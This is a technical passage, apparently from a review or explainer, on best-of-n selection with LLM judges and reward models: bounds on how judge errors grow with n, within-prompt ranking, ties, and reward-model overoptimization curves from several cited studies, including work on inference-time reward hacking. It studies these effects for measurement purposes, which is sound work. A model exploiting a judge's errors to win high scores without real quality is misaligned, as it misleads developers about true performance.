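Gui and colleagues use the same integral for true quality. It depends on the order of the scores but not their values, and this form applies only when no two outputs tie. When outputs tie, A(u) has to be averaged over the tied group. In the accept-or-reject example, that group is the 27% of outputs that the judge accepts.

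### How far agreement can fall

Even in the worst case, the agreement rate on random outputs puts a limit on the damage. Suppose the judge misjudges a share e of random outputs. The selected output can be one of these only if at least one of the n outputs is misjudged. For independent draws, the probability that none is misjudged is (1 − e)^n, so

share of selected outputs misjudged ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^n ≤ n·e.

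The last step holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. The weights give the same result, since n·u^(n−1) is at most n. An output is therefore at most n times as likely to be selected as to be drawn at random.

A judge with 95% agreement on random outputs has e = 0.05. By the first bound, it misjudges at most 56% of selected outputs at n = 16 and at most 96% at n = 64. The simpler bound n·e gives 80% at n = 16 and a meaningless 320% at n = 64, so it helps only when e is much smaller than 1/n. To guarantee 90% agreement on selected outputs from these bounds alone, a developer would need a judge with about 99.34% agreement on random outputs for n = 16 and 99.84% for n = 64. Few judges of open-ended text come close to that, partly because people don't agree with each other that often.

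The worst case occurs when the misjudged outputs are the ones with the highest scores. In the worked example, e is 0.09, and the bound allows up to 78% of the selected answers to be misjudged at n = 16. The actual share is only 29%, because some rightly accepted answers have the same score as the wrongly accepted ones and can be selected instead.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, apply the n·e argument to judges that compare outputs, where e is the rate at which the judge's ranking of two random outputs differs from their ranking by true quality. They prove that when the selected output is paired with a random one, the two rankings differ at most n·e of the time. This bound grows with n, but more samples also make it likelier that a very good output is available, so their guarantee for best-of-n is strongest at a moderate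 n.

The bound also shows why a test at small n can miss a fault in the judge. If a judge is unreliable only in the top 1% of its scores, the fault affects at most 4% of selections at n = 4 but up to 47% at n = 64. Gui and colleagues prove a matching result for true quality and warn against extrapolating a rising quality curve beyond the number of samples a developer has tested.

### Errors at the top and errors at the bottom

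Selection can also improve agreement. Suppose the judge misjudges only the 5% of outputs that it scores lowest. Best-of-n then selects a misjudged output only if all n outputs come from that bottom 5%, which happens with probability 0.05^n. At n = 2 this probability is 0.25%, so agreement rises from 95% on random outputs to 99.75% on selected ones.

Strict judges often make errors of this kind, because they reject some right answers but rarely accept a wrong one. The table below compares three invented judges for a model that is right 20% of the time. All three agree with the reference labels on 95% of random answers. The strict judge rejects a quarter of the right answers and accepts no wrong ones. The lenient judge accepts every right answer and one in sixteen of the wrong ones. The developer picks at random among the answers the lenient judge accepts. The misled judge accepts the same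 answers as the lenient judge but gives its highest scores to the wrong ones, perhaps because they sound more confident.

| Judge | Agreement on random answers | Agreement on best-of-16 answers | Best-of-16 answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 99.6% | 93% |
| Lenient | 95% | 80% | 79% |
| Misled | 95% | 44% | 43% |

The misled judge reaches the bound exactly, because it misjudges 56% of the answers it selects. A developer who knew only the agreement rate on random answers could not tell these judges apart. The developer could identify the strict judge from its false-positive rate, but the other two judges share the same rate and differ only in how they rank the answers they accept.

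*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for training, which also puts increasing weight on high scores. It considers judges that rank some outputs in exactly the reverse of their true order. If the reversed outputs are the best ones, the trained model looks acceptable after light training but gets much worse with heavier training. If the judge ranks the top 10% correctly and gets the other 90% wrong, the model quickly approaches the best achievable result. A judge that is wrong about most outputs can therefore be nearly ideal for selection. These calculations assume idealised judges, and real ones seldom reverse an order exactly.

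Experiments with real reward models also suggest that a judge's average accuracy only partly predicts how optimising against it affects true quality. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) used one reward model as the judge and another as the standard of true quality. Among pairs with similar accuracy, optimising against the judge hardly lowered true quality in one pair, while others showed a clearly different pattern.

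With two samples, developers can tell whether selection helps from an average measured on random outputs. The judge's choice matters only when one answer is right and the other wrong, so selection improves on a single sample exactly when the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one more than half the time. With many samples, the result depends instead on whether right or wrong answers get the highest scores, as Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) show in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. A judge that usually scores right answers above wrong ones can therefore still select badly from many samples if its highest scores go to wrong answers.

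The worst case seems to be uncommon, however. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per prompt, and checked whether the answers in the top eighth of a judge's scores were right more often than the average answer. They were in all but 6 of the 65 combinations of judge and task, and those 6 all involved the same set of programming problems. The judges' average accuracy at ranking right answers above wrong ones was also about as good a predictor of where limiting n would help as direct examination of the top scores. Average accuracy is therefore informative for most of these judges, though it can't rule out poor accuracy among the top-scored answers.

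But selecting better-than-average answers is easier than achieving agreement on them. In the worked example, 70% of the selected answers are right, compared with 20% of random ones, yet the judge still approves far too many of the selected answers.

### A best-of-16 test with hidden unit tests

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how approval and true quality diverge under best-of-n. Most of the paper concerns models trained against a judge, but this experiment involved no training. A small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The same model then judged all 1,920 programs based on the problem and the program, without access to the unit tests that provided the reference labels.

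For each number of samples k, Zhou compared how often the judge approved the selected program with how often that program passed the tests. When the judge accepted several programs, the choice among them was random, as in the worked example. Zhou averaged over every possible set of k programs from the 16, so the results don't depend on the order in which the model wrote the programs.

| | One program | Best of 16 |
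|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | about 47% | about 88% |
| Program passes the tests | 27% | 29% |
| Gap | 0.20 | 0.588 |

The approval rate almost doubled, but the programs hardly improved. The 95% confidence interval for the final gap is 0.506 to 0.669. When Zhou had the model write new sets of programs, the gap averaged 0.547.

We would expect some rise in approval with any judge, because 16 programs offer more chances to find one it accepts, but with a good judge the pass rate would have risen too. The gap between the approval rate and the pass rate equals the share of selected programs that the judge wrongly approved minus the share it wrongly rejected. The judge must therefore have been wrong about at least 58.8% of the selected programs, so agreement on them was at most about 41%. In a separate check on single programs for the same problems, the judge accepted about 88% of the right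 programs and 44.5% of the wrong ones. With 30% of the programs right, that implies about 65% agreement.

The same figures give a precision of about 46%. If every problem had been equally hard, a random choice among accepted programs should have passed the tests about that often, but it passed only 29% of the time. The most likely explanation is that the problems differed in difficulty, and on many of them the judge had only failing programs to choose from.

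Zhou then had other models judge the same 1,920 programs, so any difference in the gap came from the judge. With Qwen3-8B, which is 4.7 times larger than the original judge, the gap fell to 0.378, and it fell further when Qwen3-8B had to write its own solution first. Zhou also gave three judges from other model families a strict and a more lenient version of the instructions.

| Judge | Gap at best-of-16, strict instructions | Gap at best-of-16, lenient instructions |
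|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.522 | 0.637 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.106 | 0.722 |
| Ministral-3-8B | −0.094 | 0.155 |

A negative gap means that more of the selected programs passed the tests than the judge approved. Llama's results changed the most. On single programs, it accepted 10% of the right ones and none of the wrong ones under a strict prompt, but 97% of the right ones and 92% of the wrong ones under a more balanced prompt. With the strict prompt, it resembles an extreme version of the strict judge in the earlier table, because its approvals were reliable but very rare. It was not a good judge of code under either prompt, and a small change in wording was enough to shift its errors from rejecting right programs to accepting wrong ones.

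A smaller experiment used the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students. Ministral-3-8B wrote 16 answers to each problem and judged them itself under the strict instructions. The gap at best-of-16 was 0.348, but this result is less reliable because 21% of the outputs were cut off and 32% had no readable final answer. Zhou therefore also measured the gap for a single answer in two ways. It was 0.143 on the 300 complete and readable answers, and 0.090 on the full set when every unusable output was counted as rejected by the judge. These checks confirm that the judge was too generous with single answers, but they don't measure how much selection added.

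The experiments cover few problems, and all the judges are small. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger, and the improvement from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-8B suggests that they would have smaller gaps on these problems. They would probably also write better programs, which would limit the gap because it can't exceed the share of selected programs that are wrong. If 95% of the selected programs pass the tests, even a judge that approves all of them overstates the pass rate by only 5 percentage points.

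## Ranking answers to one prompt

Checks of a judge's agreement with reference labels usually pool outputs from many prompts, some much easier than others. A judge that gives high scores on easy prompts and low scores on hard ones will agree well with the labels, even if it can't distinguish good from bad answers to the same prompt. But best-of-n always compares answers to the same prompt, so scoring easy prompts higher doesn't help the judge choose.

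*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. Suppose a model gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard questions right 5% of the time. Every answer to an easy question scores 0.95, and every answer to a hard one scores 0.05. Labeling answers correct if they score above 0.5 and incorrect otherwise would be right for 95% of random answers. Yet all the answers to any one question have the same score, so best-of-n chooses among them at random and gains nothing.

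They found a milder version of this in nine language models that rated their own answers. When a model rated each answer 0 or 1, its ratings matched its accuracy across questions better than those from any other method. But given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, this method favoured the right one only 52.2% of the time. Using the probability the model assigned to a rating of 1 instead raised this to 62.3%.

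Researchers in machine translation test for the problem. Their 2024 comparison of automatic scoring methods included one that looks only at the source text, so it gives every translation of a passage the same score. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) argues that a sound measure of agreement should rank this method low. According to *Ties Matter* (2023), the organisers of these yearly comparisons historically calculated agreement separately for each source passage and averaged the results, but in 2021 they pooled all the translations.

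### Prompt averages and remainders

The score of answer i to prompt x can be split into two parts:

S(x, i) = P(x) + W(x, i).

P(x) is the average score of all the answers to prompt x, and W(x, i) is answer i's score minus that average. True quality splits in the same way. Since P(x) is the same for every answer to the prompt, the answer best-of-n selects depends only on W(x, i). The table gives a made-up example with two prompts and two answers to each.

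| Prompt | True quality | Score | Remainder of quality | Remainder of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 0.80 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Easy | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Hard | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hard | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.05 | +0.05 |

The judge ranks both pairs in the wrong order, so best-of-2 always keeps the worse answer. The correlation between the remainders is −1, the worst possible. But the overall correlation between score and quality is 0.95, because both differ far more between the two prompts than between answers to the same prompt.

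In general, let b be the share of the variance in scores that lies between prompts, and c the same share for true quality. The overall correlation is then

r = √(b·c) · r(between) + √((1 − b)(1 − c)) · r(within),

where r(between) is the correlation between the prompt averages and r(within) is the correlation between the remainders. There are no other terms because the remainders average zero on every prompt, so they can't correlate with the prompt averages. In the example, b and c are both 0.973, which gives 0.973 − 0.027, or 0.95.

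### A best-of-4 test on Chatbot Arena prompts

Landesberg measured both correlations on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. Each prompt had four candidate answers, and GPT-5 separately scored each answer from 0 to 100. The correlation between these scores and the reference labels was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts.

Differences between prompts account for 74% of the variance in the scores and 81% of the variance in the labels, so the formula gives a weight of 0.77 to the correlation between prompts and 0.22 to the correlation within them. Ranking answers to the same prompt therefore contributed only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. If the judge had ranked the answers to each prompt at random, the overall correlation would still have been about 0.41. If its scores had correlated perfectly with the labels within each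 prompt, the overall correlation would have been about 0.63. A developer who saw only the overall figure could easily misjudge how well the judge selects among answers to the same prompt.

To measure selection directly, Landesberg uses recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice).

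Each term is the true quality averaged over all prompts. Recovery is 100% for a perfect judge, 0% for a random choice, and negative for a judge that does worse than random. In the earlier example with four answers, recovery was −27% because the judge's choice was slightly worse than the average answer.

GPT-5's recovery was 21.0% (95% confidence interval 18.9% to 23.3%). Its top-choice accuracy, the share of prompts on which it picked the best answer, was 31.6%, compared with 25% for random choice. Top-choice accuracy counts every wrong pick the same, however close it was to the best answer, so recovery is usually more informative.

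Under the normal model, a correlation of 0.27 within prompts should give a recovery of 27%. The actual recovery was six percentage points lower, which Landesberg attributes mainly to ties. The same formula worked fairly well for five other judges, which scored answers to a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
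| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The correlation within prompts predicts each judge's recovery to within about six percentage points, while the overall correlation overestimates it for all five. However, the overall correlation ranks the judges in the right order, and the correlation within prompts swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. The overall correlation is the usual check, and it may be better for choosing between judges than its critics suggest, at least when the judges differ as much as these.

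The two correlations were closer on a set of 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, where the labels recorded only whether an answer was correct. Differences between problems accounted for only 30% of the variance in these labels. The overall correlation was 0.38, the correlation within problems was 0.30, and recovery was 30%.

### Ties and direct comparisons

The judge gave equal scores to about 67% of pairs in the main test, while the reference labels tied on only 16%. On 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the judge's highest score. The choice among those top answers is then random, even when the judge has correctly ruled out the worst answers.

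The small number of different scores, about 20, explains little of the loss by itself. In a simulation by Landesberg, rounding continuous scores to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, while rounding to five levels lowered it to 40.8%. A more likely cause is that judges give most answers the same few scores. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) found that the judge, GPT-4.1-nano, gave exactly 0.85 to 61% of 480 answers from a related dataset.

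Some ties are reasonable because similar answers are often about equally good. In Sood's sample, the judge declared a tie on 12 of 14 pairs of answers from the same model with the same instructions, but on only 2 of 20 pairs in which one answer was deliberately bad.

One remedy is to show the judge two answers together and ask which is better. Landesberg tried this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery in best-of-2 rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The pairs included 500 with a deliberately bad answer, which made both methods look better. But direct comparison also helped on the harder cases. In 3,662 pairs, the answers had tied under separate scoring although their labels differed. When GPT-5 expressed a preference in these pairs, it chose the better answer 78.5% of the time, so it had information about quality that was missing from its separate scores.

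The improvement didn't carry over to a strict best-of-4 test, in which the judge compared every answer with every other. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge on 100 prompts, recovery was 12.3% from direct comparisons and 26.2% from separate scores. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, recovery was 68.6% from comparisons and 79.8% from scores. Four answers require six comparisons instead of four scores, and GPT-4.1-mini used 2.4 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) for the comparisons as for the scores.

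Direct comparison has two disadvantages with four answers. The judge has to choose even between answers of nearly equal quality, where it makes more mistakes. In the best-of-2 test, its accuracy on previously tied pairs ranged from 66.3% when the labels were close to 94.1% when they were far apart. Its verdicts can also conflict, as when it prefers the first answer to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

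In a larger analysis of 3,741 prompts, recovery instead rose from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons. Neither result settles whether direct comparison helps in best-of-4, so a developer would have to test it with the intended judge and number of answers.

### Answers from a single model

Best-of-n usually draws all its candidates from one model with one set of instructions. In Landesberg's main test, only two of the four answers to each prompt came from the same model with the same instructions. A third came from that model with different instructions, and the fourth from a larger model. A judge might do well on such a set by recognising the larger model's style, which wouldn't help it choose among answers from a single model.

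A small pilot came closer to typical use. Llama-3.3-70B wrote four answers to each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini scored them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference labels. The correlation was 0.70 overall, much higher than in the main test, but only 0.29 within prompts. Recovery was 2.2%, while the normal model would have predicted 29%. The judge picked the best answer 27.4% of the time, barely more often than chance. Ties on 69.4% of pairs probably explain part of the shortfall in recovery, but 24 prompts are too few to rule out bad luck.

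Adding bad candidates makes a judge look better at choosing than it is. The main dataset also contained a fifth, deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the other four. Measuring recovery instead of overall agreement is therefore not enough if the test candidates are easier to tell apart than the ones it will judge in use.

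### Poor choices and overstated scores

A judge can choose badly without producing a winner's curse. If it gives all four answers the same score, best-of-4 returns a random answer and recovery is zero, but on average the score overstates that answer's quality no more than it would for any random output. A judge whose scores vary widely for reasons unrelated to quality would also have zero recovery, but its top scores would be far too high.

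Landesberg doesn't compare the selected answers' scores with their labels, so the size of the winner's curse in this test is unknown. The many ties suggest that it was smaller than the low recovery might imply, but it could still have been present, as the earlier example of an accept-or-reject judge shows.

The reference labels are another weakness. Landesberg took them from an earlier project and doesn't say who or what assigned them. They probably come from *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which describes the same five kinds of answers to Chatbot Arena prompts. The labels in that paper were scores from the same version of GPT-5 that served as the judge in the later study. If the later study reused those labels, its main test compares GPT-5 with itself, and GPT-5's errors may appear in both the scores and the labels.

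That would make the correlation of 0.47 surprisingly low, especially since GPT-5.2 reached 0.87. GPT-5's recovery from separate scores was also 79.8% in the 40-prompt test but 21.0% in the main one, and Landesberg doesn't explain the difference. The main test is good evidence that a judge can have high overall agreement and still select poorly, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how well GPT-5 selects.

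### Choosing from larger sets

*Time to REFLECT*, published in May 2026, also tests selection, using its planted faults instead of another judge's labels. Judges had to score the original above a single faulty copy. The best judge for each kind of fault did so 45.7% of the time for faults in reasoning, 54.5% for faults in tool use and 47.5% for faults in the final report. A coin flip would succeed 50% of the time, but ties count as failures, so a judge that often misses the fault and gives both versions the same score can do worse.

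In a second test, the original had to outscore four to seven faulty copies at once. Accuracy fell, more so for records of the agents' steps than for their final reports. Some of this drop was inevitable, because outscoring every copy is harder than outscoring one. The table shows how large a drop to expect if the scores of originals and copies are independent and normally distributed with the same spread.

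| Accuracy on single pairs | Against four copies | Against seven copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 75% | 48% | 37% |
| 90% | 74% | 65% |

Multiplying the accuracies on single pairs would exaggerate the fall, because the four comparisons all involve the same original and so aren't independent. If the judge happens to score the original highly, it is likely to beat every copy. A judge with 75% accuracy would get four independent comparisons all right about 32% of the time (0.75⁴).

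*Time to REFLECT* attributes the larger fall for records of agents' steps to the difficulty of comparing several long records. But under its scoring rule the judge scores each candidate separately, so adding candidates doesn't make any single judgement harder. The fall would be evidence of a further problem only if it were larger than expected from the pair results, and the paper doesn't check whether it is.

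Top-choice accuracy can fall even as the selected outputs get better on average. In REFLECT, every added candidate is faulty, but in best-of-n an added answer may be better than all the others. In the normal model with equal variances for quality and noise, the selected output's average quality rises from 0.73 with four answers to 1.25 with sixteen, even though the judge picks the best answer less often.

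## How overoptimization grows with n

In the normal model with equal variances for quality and noise, going from 4 samples to 16 raises the selected output's average true quality by 0.52. A second gain of that size requires increasing n to 100, and a third requires increasing it to 1,000. The overstatement grows just as slowly, because half of the top score's lead over the average is noise at every n.

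| n | Average highest of n standard normal draws | √(2 ln n) | Average top score | Average true quality | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Although more samples never hurt in this model, in some experiments true quality peaks and then falls as the number of samples grows, while the score keeps rising. Researchers call it overoptimization when selecting too hard on a score causes this gap.

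### The highest of n draws

About one draw in 44 from a standard normal distribution exceeds 2, one in 740 exceeds 3, and one in 32,000 exceeds 4. Each further step up therefore takes many more samples than the last.

A short proof gives the rate. Let M be the highest of n standard normal draws X(1), …, X(n), and let t be any positive number. Since M is one of the draws, e^(tM) is at most the sum of all the e^(tX(i)). Each of these terms averages e^(t²/2), so e^(tM) averages at most n·e^(t²/2). The exponential function curves upward, so e^(t·E[M]) is no larger than the average of e^(tM). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

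E[M] ≤ (ln n)/t + t/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln n), where it equals √(2 ln n). This bound is a third too high at n = 16 and 15% too high at n = 1,000, and the relative error approaches zero as n grows. The proof doesn't require independent draws, so the bound also holds for a model that keeps writing similar answers, though such a model gains less from selection.

### KL divergence

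Papers on overoptimization usually plot true quality against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead of n. The KL divergence measures how far selection has moved the distribution of outputs. If the model writes output y with probability p(y), and best-of-n returns it with probability s(y), the KL divergence is the average of ln(s(y)/p(y)) over selected outputs. It is zero when selection changes nothing. One nat, the unit of KL divergence, corresponds to selection making an output about 2.7 times as likely.

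For best-of-n, the ratio s(y)/p(y) is the weight n·u^(n−1) from earlier, where u is the output's quantile. Its logarithm is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. Among selected outputs, ln u averages −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to 1.8 nats at n = 16, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. Their counterexample is a model that writes one of two outputs with equal probability. Selection can at most double the probability of the better output, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula gives 1.8 nats at n = 16 and keeps growing.

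The formula is exact when outputs never repeat and no two have the same score. If scores don't tie and the model's most likely output has probability δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. If δ is one in a million, the error is less than 0.0005 nats at n = 16. Most long answers are far less likely than that, so the formula works well for them. It is inaccurate for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", where the model often gives the same output. It is also inaccurate when scores tie. The accept-or-reject judge from the earlier example accepts 27% of answers, so best-of-n can multiply an accepted answer's probability by at most 1/0.27, and the KL divergence stays below 1.31 nats at any n.

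Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that if true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a method that moves the distribution by a KL divergence of K nats can raise average quality by at most σ√(2K). This limit is proportional to d = √KL, which makes d a convenient horizontal axis. For all four values of n in the table, the average highest draw is between 1.29 and 1.33 times d, so the normal model predicts that score and true quality both rise almost linearly with d.

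### The experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Gao and colleagues tested this in 2022 with language models from the GPT-3 family. Measuring true quality at many values of n would have taken too many human labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. This model labelled pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. They then trained judges of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. A model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote the answers, and the judges selected among them.

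True quality rose at first and later fell. The curves fitted the formula

true quality = d(a − b·d),

where a random answer has an average quality of zero, and a and b are positive constants that depend on the judge. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen.

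The formula is a parabola in d with slope a − 2b·d, so it peaks at d = a/(2b), where true quality is a²/(4b). For example, with the invented values a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.25. There d² is about 5.06 nats, which corresponds to n = 428.

| n | d | a·d | b·d² | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.22 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.71 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
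| 428 | 2.25 | 2.02 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.19 | 1.18 | 1.01 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.85 | 2.00 | 0.85 |

The peak is very flat. A developer who stopped at n = 100 would get 98% of the maximum quality with less than a quarter of the samples needed to reach it. Going far past the peak also does limited damage, since n = 60,000 is about as good as n = 16. But it takes thousands of times as many samples, and the judge's scores don't show the decline because they keep rising.

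Larger judges had higher peaks, and both constants changed smoothly with the judge's size. More training data also helped, substantially so when the number of comparisons was quadrupled, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. When a model with 6 billion parameters wrote the answers, selection improved them less, but the peak came at almost the same KL divergence.

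Gao and colleagues found a formula for true quality but no satisfactory one for the judge's own scores, which rose in a slightly curved line. Their experiment therefore gives no formula for how much the judge overstates quality.

### What a and b may represent

Gao and colleagues interpret the constant a in terms of regressional Goodhart. The judge's score and true quality both rise roughly in proportion to d at first, but true quality rises less steeply, which they attribute to selection on noise. The normal model supports this interpretation because it predicts two nearly straight lines. When quality and noise have equal variances, the slope is about 0.92 for true quality and twice that for the score.

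"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes b, the coefficient that bends the curve downward, mainly to extremal Goodhart, because the selected answers become less like the judge's training examples as n grows. If so, larger judges cope better with unusual answers, since they had a smaller b. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly, and noise with heavier tails than the normal distribution could also bend the curve downward.

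The formula can't hold for every n either. It predicts that quality eventually falls without limit, but best-of-n can never return anything worse than the model's worst output.

The averages don't show what happens on a single prompt. In one published example, the question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and the judge had 12 million parameters.

| n | Selected answer | Judge's score | Reference model's score |
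|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The reference model's scores fell and then recovered as n increased, and the answer at n = 30,000, a pothole, scored highest of the four. The correct answer to the riddle is a sponge, so the apparent recovery came from a scoring error by the reference model.

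The main weakness of a synthetic reference is that it can show where a judge departs from the reference model, but not where both depart from what people want. The judge and reference model also had the same architecture, and the judge was trained on the reference model's labels, so they may share errors. With human labels, true quality might well peak earlier or lower. The reference model's labels were also cleaner than human ones, because they were always consistent with each other.

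### Curves from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments often use problems with known answers, so they don't need a synthetic reference. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) had the small model Phi-3-Mini write 20,000 answers to each problem and simulated best-of-8,192 with four judges. The table gives the gain in accuracy over a single answer on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and MATH (harder problems).

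| Judge | Parameters | Lift on GSM8K | Lift on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | 4.1% | 15.4% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | 12.1% | 41.7% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | 13.1% | 21.7% |

With the weakest judge, selecting from 8,192 answers to the arithmetic problems was worse than taking one at random. The other three judges still helped at that n, though they may have helped more at a smaller n. A larger judge wasn't always better, since the one with 3 billion parameters did much better on MATH than the one with 7 billion.

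Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found large declines at much smaller n, again with OASST as the judge. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters generated the answers. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell with two newer but small judges, so the problem isn't limited to OASST.

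These declines come from weak judges, and Gui and colleagues found few such declines in 2026. In one of their tests, a Qwen model wrote 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500 (a selection of 500 MATH problems), and four reward models scored them. When the judges were given both the question and the answer, no judge's accuracy showed a statistically supported decline as n grew. When they were given only the answer, one judge's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at n = 4 and had dropped by six percentage points at n = 256. Most of that drop disappeared when a placeholder replaced the question, so the unusual format may have caused more of it than the missing information did.

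Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, stayed closer to the 2022 design. They took 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each, used a reward model trained on human preferences as the reference, and trained judges of only 44 million parameters on comparisons labeled by that model. Some curves of reference score against n rose and then fell, some fell from the start, and some recovered at large n after an early decline or a flat stretch. The rise and fall was more pronounced when the judge was trained on fewer comparisons or when the researchers added 25% label noise.

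True quality can change direction more than once as n grows, although Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that it can do so at most once for any judge. Suppose an answer is right if the judge's score for it falls between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and wrong otherwise. The selected answer is then right 40% of the time at n = 1, 59% at n = 4, 1% at n = 100 and more than 99.9% at n = 100,000. Gui and colleagues prove a weaker result, that the curve of true quality against n can't change direction more often than average true quality does as the judge's score rises. A developer who sees quality fall therefore can't assume that it will keep falling, or that the first peak is the highest.

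The training data may limit the judge before n does. Aouad and colleagues used a reference model with 70 billion parameters, trained judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that true quality improved roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. The formula explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in their results. Gao and colleagues had varied the amount of data too, but without finding such a clear pattern.

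The theory behind the formula gives a second limit on the improvement, σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. As a rough illustration, if M = 300,000 comparisons are spread evenly over 1,000 unrelated prompts, p is 1/1,000. The limit set by the data then becomes the tighter one at about 6.4 nats, or n ≈ 1,600. Doubling the comparisons would raise this limit by only 5%. A judge that can apply what it learned on one prompt to others has a larger p and so a higher limit.

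### Whether best-of-n is optimal

If true quality can fall as n grows, another way of using the same scores might work better than picking the highest-scoring output. Two theoretical papers that share an author, Adam Block, reach different conclusions about this.

Huang and colleagues measure success by average true quality and compare best-of-n with a stronger model that writes good outputs more often. They measure the judge's error by ε, the root-mean-square difference between its scores and true quality on random outputs. With few samples, best-of-n can fall short of the stronger model because there may be no good output to choose, and this shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/n. With many samples, the judge's errors do more harm. Best-of-n makes any output at most n times as likely as in a single draw, so the mean squared error on selected outputs can be as high as n·ε², which allows a shortfall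 of √n·ε.

If ε = 0.001 and we ignore constants and logarithms, both shortfalls are 0.01 at n = 100. A smaller n increases the first and a larger n increases the second, so the best guarantee for best-of-n is a shortfall of about 0.01, or ε^(2/3) in general. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases best-of-n has a shortfall at least about this large for every n, and that a more cautious selection rule can guarantee a shortfall of no more than about ε, or 0.001 here.

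Sriraman and Block instead measure the win rate, which is how often the selected output is truly better than a random one, counting a tie as half a win. They again measure the judge's error as the share of random pairs it ranks wrongly. By these measures, best-of-n with a properly chosen n comes within a logarithmic factor of the best guarantee possible for any selection rule.

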